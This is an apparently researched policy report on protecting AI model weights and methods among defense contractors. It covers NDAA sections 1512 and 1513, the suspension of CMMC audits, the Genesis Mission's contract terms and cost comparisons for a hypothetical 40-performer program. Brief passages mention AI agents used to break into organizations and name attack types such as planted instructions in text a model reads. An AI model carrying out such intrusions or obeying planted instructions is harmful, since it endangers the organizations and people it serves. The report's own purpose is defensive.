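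The invented bracket maker has 50 employees and one IT person. If the number of new flaws in its software doubles from 500 a year to 1,000, and attackers use one in every hundred, about 10 of the 1,000 are dangerous. The IT person doesn't know in advance which 10, and spending 15 minutes on each flaw would take 250 hours, up from 125. That is more than six weeks of full-time work.

Automatic updates remove much of this work, because one update can fix many flaws. They help least with programs and factory machines that somebody has to update by hand. The Australian firm left its helpdesk software unpatched for about a year, long before AI was finding so many flaws.

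Defenders also have less time to act. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos produced a working attack on the first try in more than 83 percent of cases, American Banker reports. Software updates can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. With a capable model, they could probably build an attack on that flaw before a small company installed the update.

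For SL3, RAND suggests installing critical updates within two days on personal devices and within seven on main systems. An IT person on a two-week vacation would miss both deadlines. RAND also suggests a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 percent of the staff if that is more. Two dozen people would be nearly half of the bracket maker's employees. RAND wrote these numbers for AI developers, not small manufacturers, but they are reason to think a company the bracket maker's size can't safely hold a copy of valuable weights on its own network.

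Small companies have also had some protection because a skilled hacker's time is expensive and most machine shops aren't worth weeks of it. AI agents can do part of a hacker's work cheaply and try many companies at once. Chowdhary notes that Chinese state hackers had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organizations by November 2025. RAND's scale measures attackers in people and months, so it may now underestimate what an attacker can do with a given budget. An attacker with $10,000 and good agents might manage some operations that RAND assigned to a ten-person group. That is a guess, but it is consistent with one case in which a new startup's agents got into a leading AI company's business systems in less than 12 hours.

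Defenders can use the same technology. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that companies still tracking flaws with a spreadsheet and a weekly meeting probably won't keep up, and recommends automating part of the work. It also advises companies to ask their suppliers how they are preparing. An AI agent could sort the bracket maker's 1,000 flaws in an afternoon and read its logs every night, which one person can't do. The agent would need an administrator's credentials to install the fixes as well, and anyone who stole them would control the company's whole network.

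## Attempts to extend contractor security rules to AI

In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for the companies that supply it with AI, and to build them on CMMC as far as feasible. Less than seven months later, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside audits. No draft of the AI rules appears to be public. The Department of Energy has written its own security terms for the Genesis Mission, an AI research program with nearly 300 projects.

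### What Congress ordered

The order is in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law in which Congress sets policy for the Pentagon. Section 1512 covers the AI that the Pentagon uses, and section 1513 its suppliers.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), collected in AGORA's database of AI laws, gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide security policy for AI. The policy must cover attacks specific to AI, such as malicious code hidden in a saved model file, instructions planted in text that a model will read, and attempts to copy a model by asking it many questions. The Pentagon also had to review its current practices and report to Congress by August 31, 2026.

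Section 1513 matters more for contractors because it would bind them. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), it covers any AI system that the Pentagon acquires, along with:

- its source code
- its weights
- details of the methods used to develop it
- the data used to develop it
- the software used to test whether it is trustworthy

This list includes most of what a thief would want from an AI program, but it does not include test results or the credentials of AI agents by name.

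The rules would apply to any organization that has a contract "or other agreement" with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such technology. That includes cloud companies as well as developers. It doesn't include a data-labeling company that works only for the developer, because it has no agreement with the Pentagon. Congress didn't require contractors to pass the rules on to their subcontractors, so the Pentagon would have to add that requirement, as it did in clause 7012. Congress also didn't specify whether the Pentagon "acquires" a model when it only pays for access. The section doesn't cover models that the Pentagon doesn't use at all, however capable they are.

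The Pentagon's framework must address insider threats, staff training, tampering, theft, accidental exposure, and supply chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned training data. It must also cover monitoring and incident reports. The requirements should be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. The strictest must protect the most capable models at a level similar to "national security systems", a legal category that includes the government's classified networks. That probably means at least SL4 on RAND's scale, well above what a company would reach by meeting every CMMC requirement.

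The Pentagon must, "to the maximum extent feasible," draw on NIST's security publications and extend its existing frameworks, including CMMC. It must then amend its contracting rules "or take other similar action." The alternative to amending the rules is useful because some of the Pentagon's technology agreements aren't ordinary contracts, so the rules don't automatically apply to them.

Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against any slowdown in AI development. The framework must come with a plan that includes timelines, funding and ways to measure progress. But Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It required only a status update within 180 days, by June 16, 2026.

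Congress was stricter about Chinese AI. Section 1532 of the same act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, gave contractors 30 days to stop using DeepSeek's models in their Pentagon work. A ban is much easier to write than a security standard, but a standard with no deadline can easily be put off in favor of more urgent work.

### What the Pentagon has delivered

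It is unclear whether Congress received the June update, or whether the Pentagon finished the section 1512 policy due the same day or the review due in August. The update and the review go to congressional committees, which don't have to publish them, so the lack of news is only weak evidence that the Pentagon missed those deadlines. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, noted that the update's deadline had passed and argued that the framework's content mattered more than the report.

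Other orders have pushed the Pentagon to buy AI faster. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, pointed to a January memo in which the secretary of defense declared that "speed wins". They took the memo as a sign of how the Pentagon would weigh speed against security, and urged Congress to check that the Pentagon takes risks such as tampering seriously. They also described a presidential memorandum of June 5 that gave officials 120 days, until early October, to update their procurement processes to quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. Officials had no deadline for securing what they bought.

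Another part of the act, Section 1533, may fill some of the gap. It requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, including their security. The method is due in June 2027, and assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. Systems that have fewer than 500 users a year or are used only for research don't count as major. Basumallik and colleagues warned that these exclusions could leave out some of the most powerful models.

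Newer proposals in Congress would not replace section 1513. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defense act included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models rapidly. Incident reports would help the Pentagon learn what goes wrong but wouldn't require developers to protect their model weights.

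### Fewer rules and new rules

Section 866 of the 2026 act aims instead to reduce the regulatory burden on defense companies, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. The section required the Pentagon to standardize its security requirements for contractors by June 1, 2026, reduce the number of rules that apply only to particular contracts, and report to Congress, according to *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*, a summary of the bill by the law firm Akin Gump.

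In a related House amendment, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*, Representative Turner proposed that the Pentagon check every new security requirement for duplication before adding it to contracts. It is unclear what the Pentagon did by the June deadline. Six weeks after that deadline, it suspended the CMMC audits, which also reduced the burden on contractors but didn't make the remaining rules more uniform.

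Sections 866 and 1513 are hard to reconcile. Under section 866, contractors should face the same rules in every contract, while under section 1513 the AI rules should be "narrowly tailored" to the technology each company handles and how the company uses it. The Pentagon could satisfy both by putting the same AI clause, with several levels of requirements, in every contract. Otherwise, each program office might write its own AI terms, which is the problem section 866 was meant to solve.

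### Building on a suspended program

The suspension left section 1513 and part of CMMC in place. The Pentagon can still build on the 110 requirements, the levels and the self-assessments. But it suspended the parts an AI framework needs most, which are outside audits and Level 3, the only level designed to counter state hackers. If the Pentagon extended only what remains, AI developers would assess their own security, which has worked badly for protecting CUI.

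The main reasons for the suspension, too few assessors and the cost to small companies, apply much less to AI developers. If 30 organizations develop or host the most capable models the Pentagon buys, inspecting each once a year would take up about a tenth of the 300 annual inspections that the Pentagon's own assessors might manage. Inspecting an AI developer would probably take longer than inspecting an ordinary contractor, but it would still be feasible. Frontier developers can also afford an assessment. Their smaller suppliers may not be able to, so extending the audits to them would raise the same cost problem as it did for small machine shops.

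Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the program was also suspended because companies were struggling to meet the existing standards. Any framework that adds AI requirements for the same contractors could face the same problem, since a supplier that hasn't managed to set up multi-factor login is unlikely to manage hardware limits on how fast model weights can leave its network.

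The suspension will probably also delay the AI framework, because officials have little reason to finish an extension of CMMC before they know what the program will look like. But Section 1513 requires them to build on CMMC only as far as is feasible, so they could base the strictest requirements on the rules for classified networks, and have government inspectors check compliance, without waiting for the CMMC review.

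### NIST's controls for AI systems

The Pentagon also needs a list of controls written for AI. In August 2025, NIST proposed five "overlays" for AI systems, which adapt controls from SP 800-53, its catalog for government systems, to particular uses. They would cover generative models, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The one for developers would probably be the most useful for protecting weights and training data.

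The work was still at an early stage when Congress passed section 1513 that December. Even a finished overlay wouldn't bind a contractor until the Pentagon put it into contracts, which can take years, as the wait for Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171 shows.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission better shows what security terms for a large AI program look like in practice. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025. Under the order, the Department of Energy is to build a shared platform where national laboratories, companies and universities can use government data and supercomputers to train scientific AI models.

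The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the energy secretary to set "uniform and stringent" rules for how outside collaborators access and secure data and models. The secretary must also ensure "the highest standards of vetting" for users and collaborators. The order does not specify those standards or set a deadline for them, and LawAI noted that it does not cite any new or existing regulations. A separate plan for adding outside datasets to the platform, with security measures based on risk, was due in March 2026.

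The program grew quickly. MeriTalk reported that the department signed agreements with 24 organizations in December 2025 and launched a consortium in February 2026 to serve as partners' single point of contact and handle their agreements. By October the program had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

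The most detailed public evidence of its security terms is a set of model contracts, the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), which the department posted in July. Teams can negotiate changes, so the signed agreements may differ.

The vetting rules are stricter than those for most defense contractors that handle only CUI:

- Foreign organizations can't take part without a waiver.
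- No team member may be under the ownership or control of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Belarus or another country that the US government considers a concern.
- Project leaders must disclose their funding and foreign connections, and new leaders need the department's approval before they start.
- All work must take place in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise.

The department can remove a person or organization it considers a risk, and that person or organization can't appeal. But the disclosure requirements apply mainly to the people who lead the research. An engineer who can copy the weights has to make disclosures only if the department asks, although the awardee must send the department a list of everyone on the project once a year. Unlike the rules for security clearances, these rules don't exclude foreign citizens as a group.

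The security terms are looser. This table compares them with the Pentagon's main clause for CUI.

| | Clause 7012 | Genesis model contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | CUI connected with a Pentagon contract | Data, code, weights, prompts, outputs and tests |
| Security controls | All 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | Controls suited to how sensitive the material is, with reference to NIST standards |
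| Reports of a break-in | To the Pentagon within 72 hours | To the other party "promptly" |
| Flow-down | The whole clause, to subcontractors with covered information | Applicable security terms, at every tier |
| Government visits | Under a separate clause | Yes, including to organizations lower in the chain |

The Genesis contracts improve on clause 7012 in two ways. They name weights and training data, so nobody has to work out whether a model counts as CUI. The department must also receive a copy of the agreement among each team's members, so it should know who is on the team, which the Pentagon often doesn't know.

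The main weakness is that each team has to decide which controls suit its material. The data-use agreement calls for limited access and logs of who did what, but it doesn't require a security score, a certificate or an outside assessment. The order called for uniform standards, but teams across the 297 projects could choose very different controls.

The rules for reporting break-ins are another weak point. A university that discovers a break-in has to tell the national laboratory it works with, but the data-use agreement doesn't require it to tell the department. Awardees must separately report certain events to the department, including serious injuries, damage to government equipment above $50,000, and any incident likely to attract media attention, but the list doesn't mention break-ins. If the same intruder broke into several teams, each might report to a different laboratory, and the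 pattern could go unnoticed.

These terms make more sense given the work they cover, which is unclassified research that the teams can publish. One version of the contracts commits the teams to release the finished model, including its weights, under an open-source license. The contracts prohibit a team from giving unpublished data to a company under Chinese control but allow it to publish the same data, subject to export controls and safety reviews. Genesis can therefore teach us about running a program with many organizations, but little about keeping a frontier model secret.

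### The debate over a "CMMC for AI"

*Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, lists section 1513 among the act's successes. The main argument for the section is that AI developers decide how well to protect their weights, and the public can't check whether they do so. A contract rule would set a minimum level of protection for every developer that sells to the Pentagon. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the Pentagon buys so much that its rules could become the standard for the whole industry.

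The argument is sound, but CMMC shows that setting a minimum standard doesn't ensure that contractors meet it. More than eight years after the deadline for meeting NIST SP 800-171, contractors in one survey still scored themselves far below the passing mark. A minimum standard for AI would therefore need inspections from the start.

The AI rules could also take years. Crowell & Moring pointed out that CMMC began with a similar provision in the defense act for fiscal 2020, and that many contractors were still unprepared when it took effect. The process took almost six years, from December 2019 to November 2025. At the same pace, the AI rules would reach contracts in November 2031, and routine outside audits, unless suspended, would start a year later.

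That forecast may be too pessimistic, because most of the delay came from creating a system of private assessors for tens of thousands of companies. The Pentagon imposed the security requirement itself much faster, giving companies a little over two years to meet the NIST standard. It could use its own inspectors for a few dozen AI developers and avoid the need for private assessors. But the AI framework has no deadline, as the CMMC framework did.

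Critics can also argue that any checklist will lag behind the threat, and the Pentagon's continued use of an old version of NIST's standard supports them. AI developers release new models several times a year, and attackers' tools are improving about as quickly. Limiting how many people can copy the weights should remain useful, but tests for particular attacks will become outdated. The Pentagon would therefore do better to put lasting measures in the contract clause and the rest in guidance that it can update without a new regulation. Section 6601 of the act could help, since it directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

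The hardest objection to answer is that developers might avoid defense work. Officials claimed, with little evidence, that CMMC might have the same effect on small manufacturers. Large AI developers seem willing to accept some restrictions, since several have agreed to put their models on classified networks. But those agreements don't necessarily change how the companies train their models, while section 1513 could require them to secure their own code, data and weights, including those behind the commercial products that earn most of their money.

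A developer that found the security rules too expensive to follow could refuse to sell to the Pentagon or offer it only an older model. Officials who want the newest models from several vendors may weaken the rules to avoid either outcome, before any developer faces that choice.

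## Designing security for an AI program with forty performers

This section uses an invented program in which the Pentagon pays 40 organizations to develop AI models for scientific and military work. Three of them train the models and hold the weights, 12 develop training methods, and 25 supply data, evaluations or software tools. Several of the 25 have fewer than 20 employees.

The three weight holders also need the methods, so 15 organizations hold methods. The same three also receive the suppliers' work, so 28 organizations hold some of the data, tests or tools, although each supplier has only its own part.

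### Three designs

In the uniform design, all 40 performers sign the same clause and must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, and an outside assessor checks each performer. This is the easiest design to write and explain. But a company that writes test questions has to do as much as one that holds the model weights, so some suppliers pay for more security than they need. The three most attractive targets get too little, since even a perfect score probably wouldn't keep out a foreign intelligence service.

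In the tiered design, the requirements depend on what a performer holds. The 25 suppliers assess themselves against the 110 requirements, the 12 method developers need an outside assessment, and the three weight holders need facility clearances. The government could classify the models because it is paying for them. The design protects the weights much better than the methods, which stay on unclassified networks at 12 companies.

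A performer's tier can also become outdated. An evaluation company that tests all three developers' models gradually builds a comparison of their abilities and weaknesses, which is more sensitive than any one of its reports.

In the shared design, the weights, the unpublished methods, and the sensitive data and tests stay in one government-approved computing environment. Staff from all 40 performers log in and work there, but they can't take files out without approval. No performer keeps its own copy. But if the three developers start from their own commercial models, the originals would remain on their systems, and a thief could take those instead.

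### The Army's shared environment

The closest precedent for the shared design is the Army's NCODE program (Next-Generation Commercial Operations in Defended Enclaves). Gabe Camarillo, then the Army's under secretary, announced it in October 2024 as a two-year, $26 million pilot. He said the Army did business with 12,000 small companies and that about half of them were exposed to medium- or high-risk cyber threats, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to defend small businesses against hackers with NCODE secure cloud enclave* (2024).

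The original plan closely resembled the shared design. Army security experts would run an online environment where small companies could store files and work. It would be separate from the Army's own network, so companies could run their usual software without the slow approval required on military computers. Researchers in an AI program would want the same freedom, since they constantly install new software.

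The Army then changed the plan. The U.S. Army's *NEXT-GEN COMMERCIAL OPERATIONS in DEFENDED ENCLAVES (NCODE) for SMALL BUSINESS* describes a marketplace that connects small companies to verified private providers, with little government involvement in the transactions. In May 2026 the Army chose eight providers from 31 bidders to compete for orders worth up to $49 million over five years, according to the Department of War's *Contracts for May 5, 2026* (2026).

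| | What is known about NCODE |
|---|---|
| Cost | $26 million planned in 2024, then a contract worth up to $49 million through May 2031 |
| Price to the companies | Nothing at first |
| Providers | Eight selected, two of them named as active |
| Users | Capacity for up to 1,000 organizations, but no published count |
| Tools | Office software such as email and documents |
| Security results | None published |

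*A Standardized Pathway to Cybersecurity Compliance for the Defense Industrial Base*, a paper by Exostar, one of the two active providers, names both providers and gives the initial price. ExecutiveBiz's *Army Awards Eight Spots on NCODE Cybersecurity Support Contract* reports the capacity figure, which comes from Summit 7, another provider. If the Army spent the full $49 million on 1,000 organizations, each would cost $49,000 over five years, or $9,800 a year. Summit 7 also expected the full program to begin within six months of the award and eventually to serve thousands of companies.

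Camarillo said that a company working in the environment would meet all of the Pentagon's requirements, but the providers promise less. Exostar says the provider and the company divide their duties in writing, and the company is then "better positioned" to comply. The company still has to report its own compliance.

NCODE is therefore a weak precedent for an AI program. *Next-generation Commercial Operations in Defended Enclaves (NCODE)* (2024), the U.S. Army's December 2024 request to industry, describes plans to include software development and digital engineering tools, but Exostar still lists such tools as future additions. Training a large model would also take far more computing power than email and documents do. The shared platform planned for the Genesis Mission is closer in purpose, though its projects are mostly meant to produce research that teams can publish.

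NCODE shows that a shared environment takes a long time to set up, even with commercial technology. The Army took almost 19 months to get from the announcement to the May 2026 contract.

### What the designs cost and how long they take

The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside Level 2 assessment and the affirmation that follows, according to CSIS. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessor, and the rest would cover the company's own preparation, paperwork and time. The estimate assumes that the company already meets the 110 requirements.

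In the uniform design, 40 assessments at that price would cost $4.08 million and remain valid for three years. A large AI developer would pay more than a small company, so the total would be somewhat higher. It could be much higher if every performer also had to bring its network up to the standard. CSIS cites a Small Business Administration estimate that a company's total costs can reach about $594,000, or $23.8 million for all 40.

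The assessment costs in the tiered design have three parts:

- The 12 method developers would pay $1.22 million for outside assessments.
- The 25 suppliers would spend up to $1.78 million on self-assessments, if each spent the same $71,000 as for an outside assessment without the assessor's fee. A self-assessment probably takes less work than that.
- Government reviews of the three cleared developers would cost up to $315,000 over three years, at $35,000 a visit and one visit a year.

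The total is at most $3.3 million. This is lower than in the uniform design, but it excludes the cost of the isolated computers, secure buildings and background checks that make clearances expensive.

No official estimate exists for the cost of assessing a shared AI environment. If it needed one outside assessment at $102,000 and a $35,000 government review every year, the total over three years would be $207,000. The performers would still have to show that they control who logs in. Their own computers might need little inspection because, as Snodgrass noted when the 2024 rule appeared, it may exclude machines that only display a remote desktop and can't process or store the protected files. If checking each performer cost a tenth of a full assessment, the 40 checks would add $408,000, bringing the total to about $615,000.

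Office tools at the Army's price would add nearly $1.2 million over three years. The computers for training would cost far more. The other designs also need such computers, but the three developers can use the ones they already have under those designs.

| | Uniform | Tiered | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment cost over three years | $4.1 million | Up to $3.3 million | About $0.6 million |
| Time before the first performers can start | 3 to 6 months | Almost none for suppliers that already comply | About 19 months for a new environment |
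| Time before all 40 can start | 3 to 6 months, if all are ready | 8 to 18 months | About the same 19 months |
| Places that hold weights | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Places that hold methods | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Places that hold data, tests or tools | 28 | 28 | 1 for the sensitive ones |

The Pentagon's own assessors usually give three to six months' notice before an inspection, according to the Department of Defense (2024). The manager would need them because the Pentagon suspended outside audits in July 2026. Any part of the Pentagon can ask them to inspect a company, and such requests get priority. Forty inspections would be about 13 percent of the 300 they might manage in a year, so they could cover this program, though not the whole defense industry.

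The range for the tiered design reflects the time needed for Top Secret clearances and, at the upper end, for specially protected rooms. In the meantime, suppliers could collect data and the developers could train small models that would be unlikely targets for theft. They could do the same work while waiting for a shared environment. Once that environment existed, a forty-first performer could probably join within weeks.

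### How the number of holders affects the risk

Suppose *n* organizations hold an asset, each has the same chance *p* of a breach in a given year, and a breach at one doesn't affect the chances at the others. Each avoids a breach with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one is breached is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The values of *p* below are illustrative, since nobody has published the real ones.

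| Number of holders | If *p* is 1% | If *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 15 | 14% | 54% |
| 28 | 25% | 76% |

If *p* is 5 percent, the uniform design has a 14 percent chance per year of losing a copy of the weights. If clearances reduced *p* to 1 percent, the tiered design would lower that to 3 percent. The shared environment would be safer only if its own risk were below 3 percent, and it would attract more determined attackers because it held everything.

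The loss also differs by asset. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so every extra holder raises the risk of theft. But a thief who breaks into one data supplier gets only that supplier's share. At the same *p*, pooling all 25 suppliers' data in one environment would make thefts rarer but much larger, leaving the average amount stolen unchanged.

The assumption that breaches are independent is doubtful. If all three weight holders use the same login software, one flaw could expose them all. In the extreme case where that flaw is the only way in, the chance of a breach is *p* instead of 14 percent, but a breach exposes all three sets of weights. An intruder may also use passwords or emails stolen from one performer to break into another. The risk *p* also varies among performers. If 14 method holders each had a 1 percent risk and the fifteenth had a 30 percent risk, the chance of at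 least one breach would be 39 percent. Bringing the fifteenth down to 1 percent would cut that to 14 percent, so the manager should look for the performer with the weakest security before trying to improve the average.

A mixture of the designs would probably suit this program best. The weights and the most valuable methods would go into a shared environment run by a cleared operator. Most of the 25 suppliers would stay outside it, assess themselves and receive very little. This makes sense only if the environment is considerably more secure than the developers' own networks, and NCODE has published no evidence that a shared environment would be. If the three developers already protect their weights better than a new operator could, the tiered design is safer.

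### The manager's choices, in order

The manager starts by deciding what to mark. A short list that names the model weights, unpublished training code, test questions and agents' credentials is easier to follow than the legal definition of CUI. The list should also name what performers may publish, or cautious performers will mark everything. Methods are the hardest to judge. Someone who knows the research has to decide whether a paper gives away an unpublished method, and the manager should appoint that person before the first paper arrives.

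The program next chooses what to withhold from each performer. An evaluation company can usually query a model without having a copy. A data company can write training examples without learning which weakness they are meant to fix, and a method developer can give its code to a weight holder to run. If *p* is 5 percent, cutting the number of method holders from 15 to 10 reduces the yearly chance of a breach from 54 to 40 percent without any new security equipment.

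The manager can then write the contract. Clause 7012 already covers breach reports and flow-down to subcontractors, but it doesn't mention model weights, and a developer might argue that a commercial model isn't covered defense information. The contract should therefore name everything on the list. Performers should also need approval before they give a listed item to a subcontractor, so the manager knows who has it, and the government should have the right to inspect every holder. The AI rules that Congress ordered in section 1513 may eventually provide standard wording.

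The check should depend on what the performer holds. Self-assessment may be enough for a supplier of ordinary data. Government assessors should inspect performers that hold weights or methods, and hired testers should try to steal a harmless file that is stored and protected like the weights. Some AI companies have already passed assessments under other security frameworks, and the Pentagon's CMMC task force has considered giving credit for overlapping work, according to Hive Systems. That would save money, but the manager would first have to confirm that the earlier assessment covered the systems that hold the weights.

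Who pays for security affects which companies take part. CSIS reports that during the CMMC rulemaking, companies asked the Pentagon to state that it would reimburse the cost of repeat assessments, and it declined. A contractor with a cost-reimbursement contract may be able to charge for security as it goes. One with a fixed-price contract has to include the expense in its bid, and a newcomer may have to pay before it wins any contract.

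CSIS suggests ten-year federal loans and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that small manufacturers can use for CMMC. Paying the performers directly would be simpler for this program. The 40 outside assessments would cost $4.08 million, about 1 percent of the budget if it were $400 million.

Last, the manager has to decide which failures would stop a performer's work, preferably before any performer has failed. CMMC's 180-day limit for fixing minor gaps may be reasonable for a missing policy document but not for an open route to the weights. In the shared design, the operator can suspend a performer's accounts within minutes, while in the uniform design the manager can stop sending files but can't retrieve the ones already sent. Stopping one of the three developers would also halt a large part of the training, so the threat to do so is believable only if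 another developer can take over its work.

### Signs that a choice is failing

| Choice | Warning sign | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What to mark | Two trained people disagree about several files out of 20, or every file has a marking | A random sample of a performer's files |
| What not to send | More organizations or accounts have access, although the work hasn't changed | Monthly access lists |
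| Which clause | A breach report names a company the manager has never heard of | Breach reports and subcontractor lists |
| Which check | Inspectors' scores are far below the performers' own, or inspectors never find a fault | Both sets of scores |
| Who pays | Small suppliers stop bidding, or leave a gap open because they can't afford to fix it | Bids and repair plans |
| What stops work | The manager extends a deadline twice and keeps sending files | Extensions and waivers |

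The manager should also worry if there are no breach reports. With 40 performers and a *p* of 5 percent, the program should expect about two breaches a year. If breaches were independent, the chance of three years without one would be about 0.2 percent. The record of defense contractors suggests that the performers are more likely to have missed intruders or kept quiet about them, though their security might be better than the manager assumed. Hired testers could help settle the question. If a performer doesn't notice them, its lack of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't been breached.

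### What the designs can't stop

None of the three designs stops an insider from taking material they have a good reason to see. The tiered design screens the weight holders' staff, but Snowden and Martin had both passed such screening. The shared environment does more to limit the damage, because the operator can log every file someone opens and cap how much anyone takes out. A cap works well for weights because they are enormous, but it doesn't stop a researcher at home from photographing a page of code on a screen.

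Methods can also leak through the people who know them, without anyone copying a file. If each of the 15 organizations with methods has 20 researchers who understand an important one, 300 people could explain one to a new employer. The shared design reduces the number of places that store the methods from 15 to one, but the same 300 people still know them. More people could learn each method if researchers from rival companies can see each other's work. To prevent that, the operator would have to give each project its own area and let people into another only when their work requires it. This would slow the exchange of ideas, which may be one reason to fund a joint program.

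Software suppliers are a problem in every design. If forty companies choose their own products, many will use the same ones, and the program manager won't know which. A shared environment has one list of products, which an expert team can check and update, but a malicious update to any of them could affect everyone's work at once. Performers would also keep using their ordinary email and meeting software outside the environment. As in the Cathedral case, an intruder might get in through that software and read what researchers tell each other about their methods, even if the environment protected the code.

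The greatest danger of the shared design is that an intruder who takes over the environment's administrator accounts could copy everything in it. The operator could reduce that danger by splitting the environment into three, one each for weights, methods and data, with different administrators and separate logins. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of a breach in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be about 6 percent, up from 2 percent for a single environment, but the chance of losing all three would be less than one in 100,000. The three would probably share a building, a cloud company or some software, which would weaken the protection. The developers would also have to bring weights, methods and data together to train a model, and an intruder who waited at that point could still take all of them.
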